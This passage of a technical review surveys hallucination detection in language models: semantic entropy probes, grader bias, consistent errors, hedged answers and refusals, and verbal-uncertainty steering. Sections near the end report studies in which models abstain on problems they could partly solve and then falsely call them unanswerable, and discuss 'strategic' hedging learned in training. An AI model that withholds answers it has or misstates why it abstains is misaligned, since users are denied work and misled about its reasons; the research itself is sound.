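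The self-distillation student also transfers between datasets, though this doesn't help decide between the explanations. Phillips and colleagues tested this on three models. Compared with a student trained on the test dataset, the transferred student lost about 5 points going from TriviaQA to MMLU and about 4 points going from MMLU to TriviaQA. They did not run the same test on either of the simpler probes. Although the loss was small, the students transferred to MMLU scored between 0.57 and 0.60, which is close to chance.

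The practical benefit of training without labels depends on how many labels an accuracy probe needs. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 graded answers were enough for useful performance on familiar data and that more labels added little. Many organisations could grade that many answers in a day or two. The label-free approach is more valuable where questions keep changing or where nobody can grade the answers.

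### From short answers to paragraphs

Most of this evidence concerns answers of a few words. The longest answers in the 2024 tests of entropy probes were single sentences averaging about 100 characters. A single entropy value makes little sense for a paragraph with ten claims, some right and some wrong, so work on longer texts has mostly used factuality probes, which score each claim separately. According to Srey and colleagues, a team that included Jannik Kossen showed in 2025 that simple probes of this kind can detect factual errors in long texts and also work on texts from other models.

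Srey and colleagues tested how far such probes transfer. They had language models write texts on 500 subjects, including people, places and books, then used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to split the texts into claims and GPT-5.4 mini to grade them. A probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states, trained on 256 graded claims from biographies, reached an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set, but averaged 0.62 over eight other sets of texts. The average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which needs no training, scored 0.67 on the biographies and 0.68 on the other sets.

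The training gave an 11-point advantage on the original biographies but a 6-point disadvantage elsewhere. The change of subject does not explain all of the drop, though. The grader had reference evidence for the original biographies but not for the other texts. It also marked 67% of Qwen's claims in those biographies as wrong, compared with 11% of its claims about books.

Probes trained on all seven short-answer datasets did better than this on Qwen. With compact inputs such as internal variance, they were among the best detectors, even though they had not trained on any long texts. On Gemma and Llama, methods that need no training, including semantic entropy computed from five samples, were often as good or better. No type of method was consistently best across models and subjects. None of the experiments included a probe trained on semantic entropy, so it remains unknown whether these probes'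 advantage in transfer extends to longer texts.

### Grading rules, answer length and the share of errors

The grader can shift an AUROC by more than the gap between two probes. If half the answers are wrong and a grader makes random mistakes on a share $e$ of them, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ appears to have

$$A'=0.5+(A-0.5)(1-2e)$$

If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, a detector with a true score of 0.80 scores 0.74. Random mistakes shift all detectors' scores in the same direction, but real graders make systematic mistakes, which may not.

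The cheapest graders count words that an answer shares with the reference. ROUGE-1, a common version, can combine the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, $P$, with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, $R$:

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "He was born in Paris", then $P=1/5$, $R=1$ and $F=0.33$. With a cutoff of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong because it is too long. Srey and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with a human grader on 100 answers from each of three datasets. ROUGE-1 matched the grader on 85% of answers from TriviaQA and 95% from PopQA, which asks about obscure entities, but on only 56% from SciQ, which asks science questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched the grader on 98%, 97% and 94%, respectively.

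A grading rule that penalises long answers will favour any detector whose score rises with length. The probability of a whole answer usually falls with every added word, so a detector based on it will appear to predict errors even when answers were marked wrong only for being long. Earlier work reviewed by Srey and colleagues found that this shared bias can change the ranking of detection methods and that language-model judges are less affected by it. A probe at the end of the answer could also score well by detecting length.

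The grading method may also have contributed to the 2024 results. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by word overlap and sentence-long ones with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. An accuracy probe trained on word-overlap labels can learn the biases of that grading rule, which may differ between datasets, while an entropy probe isn't trained on those labels. The entropy probe's lead on new datasets was 7.7 to 10.5 points with word overlap but only 2.2 and 6.2 points with the language-model graders. For Llama-2-70B, which was graded both ways, the lead was 7.9 points with word overlap and 2.2 with a language-model grader. Answer length changed along with the grader, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the later seven-model test, which used a language-model judge and in which accuracy probes did better.

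Language-model judges can be unreliable. When Srey and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 104 claims about books, it labelled all of them true. They used GPT-5.4 mini for long texts because it agreed with people more often. Phillips and colleagues used only one judge, Qwen3-8B, which was also one of the seven models they tested. They acknowledge that its biases could affect the results.

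Another common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how many answers are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the data, but its precision-recall area equals the share of answers that are wrong. In the seven-model test, the entropy probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.744 and a precision-recall area of 0.540 on TriviaQA. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.644 and a precision-recall area of 0.745 on MMLU. The second probe ranked answers less well and had the larger precision-recall area only because 64% of the answers it judged were wrong, compared with 30% for the first.

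### Acting on the warning in code generation

Code offers a stricter test because software can grade each program by running it. Rakasi and colleagues measured the correlation between an entropy probe's score and passing the tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The correlation should be close to −1 for a useful warning, but it was −0.20 for Llama-3.2-3B, −0.48 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and −0.42 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. The average entropy of the next-token predictions was a better predictor than the probe for Llama, at −0.42, but a worse one for the other two models. Llama's probes had predicted their target entropy fairly well, so their low correlation with passing is probably due to a weak relationship between that entropy and correctness.

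One method in the study sampled several programs and used the share that passed the unit tests as its score. This score reached correlations of 0.84 and 0.78 on the Llama and Qwen models. Since the tests also determine what counts as correct, the method uses the correctness labels and isn't comparable with a label-free probe.

Rakasi and colleagues then used the probe to decide when a model should try again. If the probe's score for a finished program exceeded a threshold, the model wrote new versions until the score fell below it, up to five attempts. On 31 HumanEval problems, this lowered the number of correct programs by three for Llama and by one for each of the other models. On 155 harder problems from BigCodeBench, Llama lost five correct programs and Qwen lost six, while DeepSeek, the weakest model there, gained nine. Retrying until a program passed the unit tests raised accuracy every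 time, but this was almost guaranteed because the same tests determined accuracy.

The probe's warnings may still have been useful despite the poor results. Since semantic entropy has a single value for each problem, a lower score on the third attempt must come from either noise or some feature of the new program's text that the probe associates with easy problems. Neither is a good reason to prefer that program. This kind of probe is better suited to choosing which problems need a closer check, and Rakasi and colleagues likewise suggest using it to decide when running tests is worthwhile.

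## Errors the model repeats in every sample

If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as if it had named Canberra ten times. Even a perfect entropy probe would therefore rate both answers as safe.

On such consistent errors, entropy does no better than guessing and usually does worse. An error with zero entropy can never score higher than a right answer. At best it ties, which counts as half a success in the AUROC. If a share $z$ of the right answers also has zero entropy, then

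$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{z}{2}$$

This reaches 0.5 only if the model's samples agree on every question it gets right.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a consistent error if 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all had the same meaning. On TriviaQA and SciQ, entropy separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for all other errors. By the formula, the lowest score would mean that about 73% of the right answers had zero entropy. Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, so a few of the consistent errors must have had some entropy, perhaps because the entropy calculation used a separate set of ten samples.

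### How common they are

Larger models don't seem to make fewer consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted the errors made by nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Other errors fell sharply with model size, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a growing share of the total.

Any count of these errors depends on how the researchers sample. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer with probability 0.9 at temperature 1. All fifteen samples would give that answer 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and all fifteen samples give it 83% of the time. The low temperature in the scaling study therefore adds errors to the count that the model would not always repeat at temperature 1.

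*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts an error as repeated only if all ten outputs are identical. About 12% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, met this strict criterion. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model so that its answers vary more when it is unsure.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from tests of three GPT models and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, most with 150 to 200 questions. The share of hallucinated answers for which all samples fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the models, semantic entropy detected hallucinations with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the dataset.

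However, the 99% probably includes many false merges. Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and they had written the financial texts to contain easily confused names. Two answers that differ only in a company's name can have very similar embeddings. For GPT-5.4 on these summaries, a score computed from the similarities without clustering reached an AUROC of 0.75, while semantic entropy reached 0.49. The answers must therefore have differed in ways related to correctness that the clustering hid.

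Token probabilities also reveal some errors that clusters miss. Among questions with a single cluster, the typical hallucination had less certain token probabilities than the typical right answer on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of hallucinations, depending on the dataset, looked more certain than the median right answer. An uninformative score would give 50%, so token probabilities were little or no help on some datasets.

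### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model might repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model gives a confident wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. They kept only questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. When they asked the same questions with different prompts, some of the answers became wrong. One prompt began with a child's request for help with a school project, and another, with deliberate typos, described two students who only needed to pass a test.

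For these answers, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still classified as certain. In one case, Mistral-7B-Instruct had named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. After the child's request, it named J.K. Rowling, with a first-token probability of 0.99 and an entropy of almost zero.

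Random noise in the entropy measure does not fully explain these errors. When Simhi and colleagues compared the two prompts, the errors that entropy marked as certain overlapped by 7% to 27%, depending on the model and dataset. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 3% to 11%.

*HACK*, an October 2025 follow-up by several of the same researchers, sorts hallucinations by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. It repeats the test with 56 prompts written to resemble ordinary use. When models knew the right answer but gave a wrong one, they were certain of the wrong answer in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Measured by semantic entropy, the share was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions for Mistral-7B, and 23% and 31% for its instruction-tuned version.

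In these percentages, "certain" means that entropy was below a fitted threshold, which doesn't require all ten samples to agree. The percentages also leave out errors on questions the model can't answer, which are far more common. Llama-3.1-8B failed all six attempts on 31% of the TriviaQA questions. It succeeded on all six for 66%, but erred on about 5% of those with the ordinary prompts, or 3% of all questions. Errors on known answers are thus about a tenth of its errors.

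*HACK* tested whether the models really knew the right answers by adding a vector to their hidden states that pointed from the average wrong answer towards the average right one. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors where the models had seemed to know the answer, but only 5% to 7% of the others.

They also trained linear probes, with correctness labels, to separate right answers from errors under one type of prompt. The probes did less than 5% worse under other types. That test included all errors on questions whose answers the model knew, so it doesn't establish that the probes transfer equally well for high-certainty errors. A separate comparison of methods for withholding wrong answers offers some encouraging evidence. Methods that rely on the model's certainty did much worse on high-certainty errors than on errors in general, while an accuracy probe did only slightly worse. Raising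 the share of high-certainty errors in the probe's training data to 65% further improved its results on them.

### Common misconceptions

A model can learn a common misconception from its training text and then repeat it in every sample. TruthfulQA's 817 questions target such misconceptions, so the benchmark is an extreme test for semantic entropy.

*The Confidence Manifold* reports an average entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, from five samples per question. Wrong answers were slightly less consistent on average, but entropy separated them from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.58. Probes trained on correctness labels reached 0.77 to 0.92.

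The gap seems to be specific to misconceptions. The researchers also asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. Its AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, about the same as for a simple classifier on the hidden states. On TruthfulQA it fell to 0.48, while the classifier still reached 0.93. The researchers didn't include semantic entropy in this check, but it, like the probability of "Yes", depends on what the model is inclined to say.

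Because a model learns from more than one kind of text, its hidden states can contain information that sampling misses. Training data includes both text that repeats a myth and articles that debunk it. To predict both well, a model may have to represent that the claim is a myth, even though the myth is still the most likely reply to a plain question. Ten samples show only the most likely replies. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly.

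The information a probe detects in hidden states can affect what a model says. Shifting Qwen2-7B's hidden states in the direction the probe associated with correct answers lowered the model's error rate on held-out TruthfulQA questions from 56% to 52%. Shifting them in the opposite direction raised it to 61%, while random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

The probes' scores overstate how well they would catch a model's own mistakes. The dataset supplied the right and wrong answers used to test them, and myths in supplied answers may be easier to detect than errors the model makes itself. The probes may also have learned features specific to the myths in TruthfulQA. When trained on TruthfulQA alone, they scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models.

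The experiments by Tan and colleagues are closer to real use, because their probes read each model's own answers. The ranges below cover four models and two datasets:

| Detector | AUROC, consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Accuracy probe, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
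| Accuracy probe, new dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Hidden states evidently contain some information about consistent errors, though less than about other errors. For the first column, these probes also had an advantage over an ordinary accuracy probe, because every wrong answer in their training data was a consistent error.

A second model can supply some of the missing information. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. The researchers therefore gave each answer to another model and trained a second probe on that model's hidden states. Combining the two probes raised the scores for consistent errors to 0.81–0.93 on the same dataset and 0.79–0.88 on a new one.

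Unlike all these probes, contrast-consistent search doesn't need correctness labels. It looks for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. In the TruthfulQA comparison, it scored 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 0.80 for Qwen2-7B, while semantic entropy scored 0.55 and 0.58. It was much weaker on two small GPT-2 models, at 0.54 and 0.61, and it can pick up features unrelated to truth. Still, the Mistral and Qwen results suggest that semantic entropy fails on misconceptions because it relies on agreement among samples, not because it lacks labels.

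### Rewording the question, and two meanings of "confabulation"

Sampling the same prompt again can't show whether an error depends on how the question is worded. To test for this dependence, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B up to 30 paraphrases of each question from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with different instructions and sampling settings. They called the original error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt.

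Readers who move between papers should watch this last term. In Farquhar and colleagues' Nature paper, it means an arbitrary error, one that depends on irrelevant details. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rewording corrects, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The two meanings are nearly opposite, but they overlap, because a model can be wrong every time without giving the same wrong answer:

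| Behaviour | Entropy | Nature paper | Rewording study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on some runs, wrong on others | Above zero | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer on each run, under every wording | High | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer on every run, under every wording | Zero | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer on every run, but right under another wording | Zero for the first wording | Not a confabulation, unless wording counts as an irrelevant detail | Semantic illusion |

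With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations in the newer sense, and 2% involved some expression of doubt. When one of the added instructions told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and errors with expressed doubt rose to 32%. Models will therefore express doubt about many stable errors if prompted to, although a single expression of doubt under any version of the prompt was enough to put an error in the expressed-doubt group.

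The remaining 4% were the hardest to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of them on average, compared with 36% of semantic illusions. Without the invitation, they missed about a third of each type. Results varied widely among the detectors. Of the uncertainty signals, those from internal states were the best at detecting confabulations, and doubt expressed in words was the worst.

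### How much this narrows the method's use

The Nature paper claims only that semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, and Tan and colleagues note that it acknowledges the problem with consistent ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes semantic entropy as a detector of "a subset of hallucinations". It is therefore unfair to fault the original method for missing systematic errors. The criticism is more reasonable for the probes, because the subtitle of Kossen and colleagues' paper, "Robust and Cheap Hallucination Detection in LLMs", doesn't include that restriction. A user who sees a low score also can't tell whether the answer is right or contains the kind of error the method was never meant to catch.

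How much this matters depends on the share $c$ of errors that are consistent. For a fixed set of right answers, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}=c\,A_{\text{consistent}}+(1-c)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

In experiments by Tan and colleagues, entropy has an average AUROC of 0.46 for detecting consistent errors and 0.88 for detecting other errors. Suppose these averages hold for both a small model that makes 400 errors on 1,000 questions and a large one that makes 150, and that 60 of each model's errors are consistent. The overall AUROC is then 0.82 for the small model and 0.71 for the large one, even though entropy detects each kind of error as well in the large model as in the small one.

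The error rate among zero-entropy answers also gets closer to the overall error rate as models improve. If 70% of right answers and all consistent errors have zero entropy, but no other errors do, then 12.5% of the small model's zero-entropy answers are wrong, compared with 40% of all its answers. For the large model, the figures are 9% and 15%. Entropy is therefore more useful for models that often guess than for strong models whose remaining errors are mostly consistent. Training that rewards a model for agreeing with itself can make more of its errors consistent.

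The researchers might catch some of these errors without labels by drawing the ten answers from ten rewordings of the question instead of ten runs of one prompt. For the median semantic illusion in the rewording study, 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama. If paraphrases succeed independently, ten of them would include at least one right answer 84% of the time for Gemma and 75% for Llama, and the entropy would no longer be zero. Pooling samples from two models would catch some errors that survive rewording. If one model always answers Sydney and the other always answers Canberra, the pooled entropy is 0.69. Both changes would make the training target take more computation to produce, but the finished probe would still need only one hidden state. Neither would detect a misconception that both models repeat under every wording.

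## How hedged answers and refusals are scored

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, and so does a model that says "I don't know" ten times. The clustering rule checks whether the responses mean the same thing, but not whether they give a definite answer.

Suppose someone asks a model in which Italian city a little-known composer was born. Applied strictly, the two-way entailment rule scores five sets of ten answers like this:

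| Ten answers | Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in different words | 10 | 0 |
| "A city in Italy" every time | 10 | 0 |
| "Rome, Milan or Naples" every time | 10 | 0 |
| Ten different cities, each after "maybe" | ten different | 2.30 |
| Five refusals and five times "Turin", which is wrong | 5/5 | 0.69 |

A hedge hides disagreement when it replaces the part of the answer that would have varied. This happens in the first three sets, because no sample has to name a single city. Adding "maybe" keeps the city in the answer, so the ten answers differ as much as before. The last set scores 0.69, the same as an even split between Turin and Rome, although the model has named only one city. The score would be the same if Turin were right.

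Refusals can raise entropy as well as lower it. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a refusal and $H_a$ the entropy of the definite answers. If all refusals share one cluster, the total is

$$H=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)+(1-\rho)H_a$$

A model that always names the same city has an $H_a$ of 0, and refusing half the time raises its entropy to 0.69. A model that spreads its answers evenly over ten cities has an $H_a$ of 2.30, and its entropy falls to 1.84 if it refuses half the time and to 0.56 if it refuses 90% of the time. Both models have zero entropy if they always refuse.

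Mixing hedged and plain answers also causes problems. "Rome" entails "maybe Rome" but not the other way round, so five of each would score 0.69 under the strict rule. A second set, with five answers of "a city in Italy" and five that each name a different Italian city, would score 1.50. For GPT-4's biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts it. The procedure compares each answer only with a cluster's first member, so under this rule the second set would score 0 if "a city in Italy" came first and 1.23 if a named city did.

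### Hedges in real clusterings

In practice, entailment models don't always follow the strict rule. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, lists several questions with ten sampled answers each and the cluster of each answer. When asked which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, the model declined ten times in different words, once adding a request for more details. All ten replies were in one cluster, with an entropy of 0.00.

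Another question asks when McDonald's had sold a million burgers. Only three of the ten answers gave a date, and the entailment model put 1954 and 1955 in the same cluster, which hides a contradiction. The other seven were four refusals, a request for more information and two unfinished sentences about the company. These seven formed four clusters, so the entropy of 1.42 mostly measures different ways of not answering. If they had all been in one cluster, the entropy would have been 0.61.

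The entropy stayed high when hedged answers made different claims, as expected under the strict rule. When asked for the famous piece in the opera *The Tsar Sultan*, the model named various composers and works, some with phrases such as "I believe", and the ten answers formed ten clusters. Extra detail can also split answers that agree on the main point. The printed answers about the 2013 Grand National all name the right horse, Auroras Encore, but differ on details such as the jockey and the finishing time, and the entropy was 1.83.

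*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) measured such splits on 1,000 pairs per test. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 for two correct answers of very different length, and 0.27 for a full sentence and the bare name it contains. These pairs were chosen to be difficult, which probably explains why earlier checks against human labels were much more favourable. But hedging makes answers longer, so "Rome" and "I'm not certain, but it may have been Rome" are probably at risk of a split.

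Sentence embeddings make the opposite error and can rate different answers as nearly the same. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in an answer, the two versions still had an average similarity of 0.91. Ten answers that name different cities after the same long disclaimer could therefore look like one answer. To fix this, they trained an encoder that reads each answer together with the question. Its best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Training the encoder requires labels for which answers are correct, but users can then apply it to new datasets without labels. The matching pairs used in training are always two correct answers, so its training includes no examples of two refusals that mean the same thing.

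### Verbal uncertainty

Ji and colleagues treat the doubt in an answer's wording as a quantity of its own. If $P$ is the claim, $U$ the answer and $C$ the question, verbal uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{VU}(U\mid C)=1-\Pr(P\mid U,C)$$

where the probability is the one a listener would give to the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore has a higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth".

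A language model judge scores how decisive each answer sounds. The researchers subtract each score from 1 to get an uncertainty, then average over several answers. In the examples included in the judge's instructions, a definite answer preceded by "I think" has an uncertainty of 0.2, a choice between two episodes of a TV series has 0.5, and a refusal has 1. The researchers told the answering model to hedge whenever it was uncertain, so the scores don't measure how often it hedges unprompted.

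They also sorted questions by how Llama-3.1-8B responded at a temperature of 0.1, and by whether ten further samples at temperature 1 ever gave an answer:

| Response | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 71.6% | 59.5% | 26.9% |
| Wrong | 20.3% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Declined, but some samples answered | 6.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| Always declined | 1.4% | 3.2% | 31.0% |

Questions that the model always declined to answer had high verbal uncertainty and low semantic entropy. Ji and colleagues call this an artefact of using entropy to measure uncertainty, and don't consider it a problem because declining is appropriate when the model lacks the answer. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch false statements. It is more of a concern when semantic entropy is a probe's training target, because nearly a third of PopQA would be labelled low-entropy, the same as well-known facts.

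Some errors also had low entropy, but not all were consistent errors. In one case, the low-temperature answer was "quinoline", while all ten samples gave the right answer, quinine. In other cases, the reference answer was wrong or too narrow, or the grader rejected a correct reply.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Refusals could explain much of the low correlation on PopQA, because a question the model always declines has an entropy of 0 but a verbal uncertainty of 1. For example, if the model always declined a third of the questions, another third had no entropy and no verbal uncertainty, and the rest had an entropy of 1.5 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.5, the overall correlation would be zero. Without the declined questions, it would be perfect. Llama-3.1-70B refused far less often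 on PopQA and had a correlation of 0.59 there. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B also refused fairly rarely and its correlation was only 0.15.

Ji and colleagues found that a single direction in the hidden states controls verbal uncertainty. They averaged the hidden states at the end of questions the model answered in very uncertain wording, and subtracted the average for questions it answered confidently. Directions from the three datasets were similar from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction to the hidden states made answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them less hedged. The TriviaQA direction also worked on the other two datasets. To check that the result didn't depend on the language-model judge, they instead scored answers by comparing them with stock phrases of doubt, and the direction they found this way had the same effect.

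*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes its results on Qwen3-4B as confirming this linear dimension. Boosting 20 internal features associated with uncertainty moved answers from "somewhat certain" towards uncertain ratings, and the effect was larger for improbable events than for probable ones. This supports the claim that researchers can control hedging by changing a model's internal features, but because the intervention used 20 features, it is weaker evidence for a single direction. The evidence that verbal uncertainty differs from semantic entropy comes mainly from the modest correlations.

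### Combining the two measures

A confident tone combined with scattered answers is a natural warning sign. Ji and colleagues therefore gave both measures to a logistic regression that predicts hallucination. They also trained linear probes to predict the two measures from the hidden state at the end of the question, which avoids sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Samples each new question | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
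|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.792 | 0.653 | 0.712 |
| Verbal uncertainty | Yes | 0.721 | 0.540 | 0.623 |
| Both | Yes | 0.797 | 0.660 | 0.757 |
| Semantic entropy probe | No | 0.669 | 0.541 | 0.702 |
| Both, predicted by probes | No | 0.735 | 0.572 | 0.748 |

With sampling, the combination beat semantic entropy for all three models on all three datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.722 against 0.667. Verbal uncertainty alone averaged 0.670. Without sampling, the combination still beat the entropy probe on all three datasets, but it scored six points lower on TriviaQA and nine points lower on NQ-Open than it did with sampling.

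Accuracy, which the paper describes as similar with and without sampling, is not a very informative measure here. If the test questions had the mix of responses in the earlier table, a detector that never raised a warning would be right on 80% of TriviaQA, 72% of NQ-Open and 83% of PopQA. The sampled combination was right on 81%, 70% and 81%.

Some of the gain over semantic entropy probably comes from recognising refusals. Ji and colleagues count a refusal as no hallucination, so a detector scores well by giving it a low warning score. Semantic entropy gives a low score when the model always refuses, but not when the low-temperature answer is a refusal and the other samples differ in meaning. Verbal uncertainty corrects those cases. For Llama, the gain was 4.5 points on PopQA, where refusals were common, and less than one point on each of the other datasets. This part of the gain has little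 practical value, because a reader can already see that a refusal makes no claim.

Refusals can reverse what verbal uncertainty indicates. A probe's prediction of verbal uncertainty, used as a warning score, had an AUROC of 0.68 on TriviaQA but 0.36 on PopQA, where high predicted uncertainty often meant that a harmless refusal was coming. Logistic regression can learn the right sign from graded answers, but the detector then needs labels. An alternative in the paper's appendix flags questions with high semantic uncertainty and low verbal uncertainty, which requires no graded answers.

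Ji and colleagues also used the direction to make overconfident answers more cautious, steering the model more strongly when semantic entropy exceeded verbal uncertainty by a wider margin. Averaged over the datasets, confidently worded hallucinations from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of responses. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Across four models, confident hallucinations fell by an average of about 30% in relative terms.

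Random directions produced part of this effect. On TriviaQA, they lowered the rate for Llama from 23.3% to 20.1%, close to the 19.0% for the real direction, but they were much less effective on the other datasets. Noise in entropy also did some harm. After the treatment, the model declined to answer instead of correctly naming Auroras Encore, because the varying details had made the answer look uncertain.

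### Why honest and strategic hedging score the same

Entropy depends only on how the sampled answers divide into clusters. If two models both refuse ten times, they get the same score, even if one would name ten different cities when pressed and the other would name Rome every time. The first model's refusal is honest, while the second's may be strategic, for instance because its training rewarded hedging.

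The steering experiments show that a model can refuse a question it is able to answer. When asked which third river bounds Manhattan, Llama correctly named the Harlem River. After moderate steering along the verbal uncertainty direction, it expressed uncertainty but still named the Harlem. When the steering was twice as strong, it replied that it couldn't verify the name. Ten copies of that last reply would have an entropy of zero, as would ten identical refusals of a question the model couldn't answer.

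### Forcing a definite answer

Researchers could separate the two by requiring an answer and sampling again. In the composer example, the new prompt would ask for exactly one city and rule out refusals, lists and descriptions such as "a city in Italy". They would then draw ten answers at temperature 1 and compute the entropy of the named cities. The original hedge reflected real doubt if the cities vary, but left out a preferred answer if they agree. Running the same prompt on questions the model normally answers would show how much variation the prompt itself causes.

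In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments close to this test, though they measured accuracy rather than scatter. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems whose correct answer was always true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, because the models used that word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

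The researchers then removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would get 50%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, then

$$k+\frac{1-k}{2}=0.66$$

and $k$ is 0.32. By this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the problems they had declined. Yet when asked why they had abstained, they blamed the problem at least 94.6% of the time, describing it as objectively unanswerable.

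However, the models had mostly abstained on harder problems, since accuracy on all the problems without the extra option was about 79%. They also chose "Unknown" far more often on a separate set of problems where it was the right answer. The abstentions therefore seem to reflect both real doubt and a habit of abstaining. Entropy would often fail to detect either, because the models abstained in all three repeat runs on 66.1% of the declined problems. Adding "Unknown" had little effect on multiple-choice questions with four options, so the estimate of a third may not apply to other kinds of question.

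Kim and colleagues made the opposite change, from prompts that demand an answer to a set that also invites "I don't know". As reported above, most errors that had persisted through every rewording became expressions of doubt. The models had been giving definite wrong answers partly because the prompts left them no alternative. Kim and colleagues didn't sort these errors by how much the forced answers varied, which the test would require.

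Resampling sometimes produces definite answers without forcing. On PopQA, Llama declined at low temperature but answered in at least one of ten samples for 24.9% of the questions. These samples could serve as a partial check, but they exclude the questions the model refuses most consistently.

The test assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer will give different answers when asked repeatedly, but training can make that assumption false. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that reinforcement learning for correctness gives every wrong answer the same reward of zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree. A model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer. If it is later forced to answer, its consistency will make it look as if it had been concealing knowledge. Training that directly rewards agreement would make this mistake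 more likely.

Their remedy rewards correct answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing. With $Q=1$ for a correct answer, $Q=0$ for a wrong one, and $\hat p$ for the share of other samples that agree with it, the extra reward is

$$Q\hat p+(1-Q)(1-\hat p)$$

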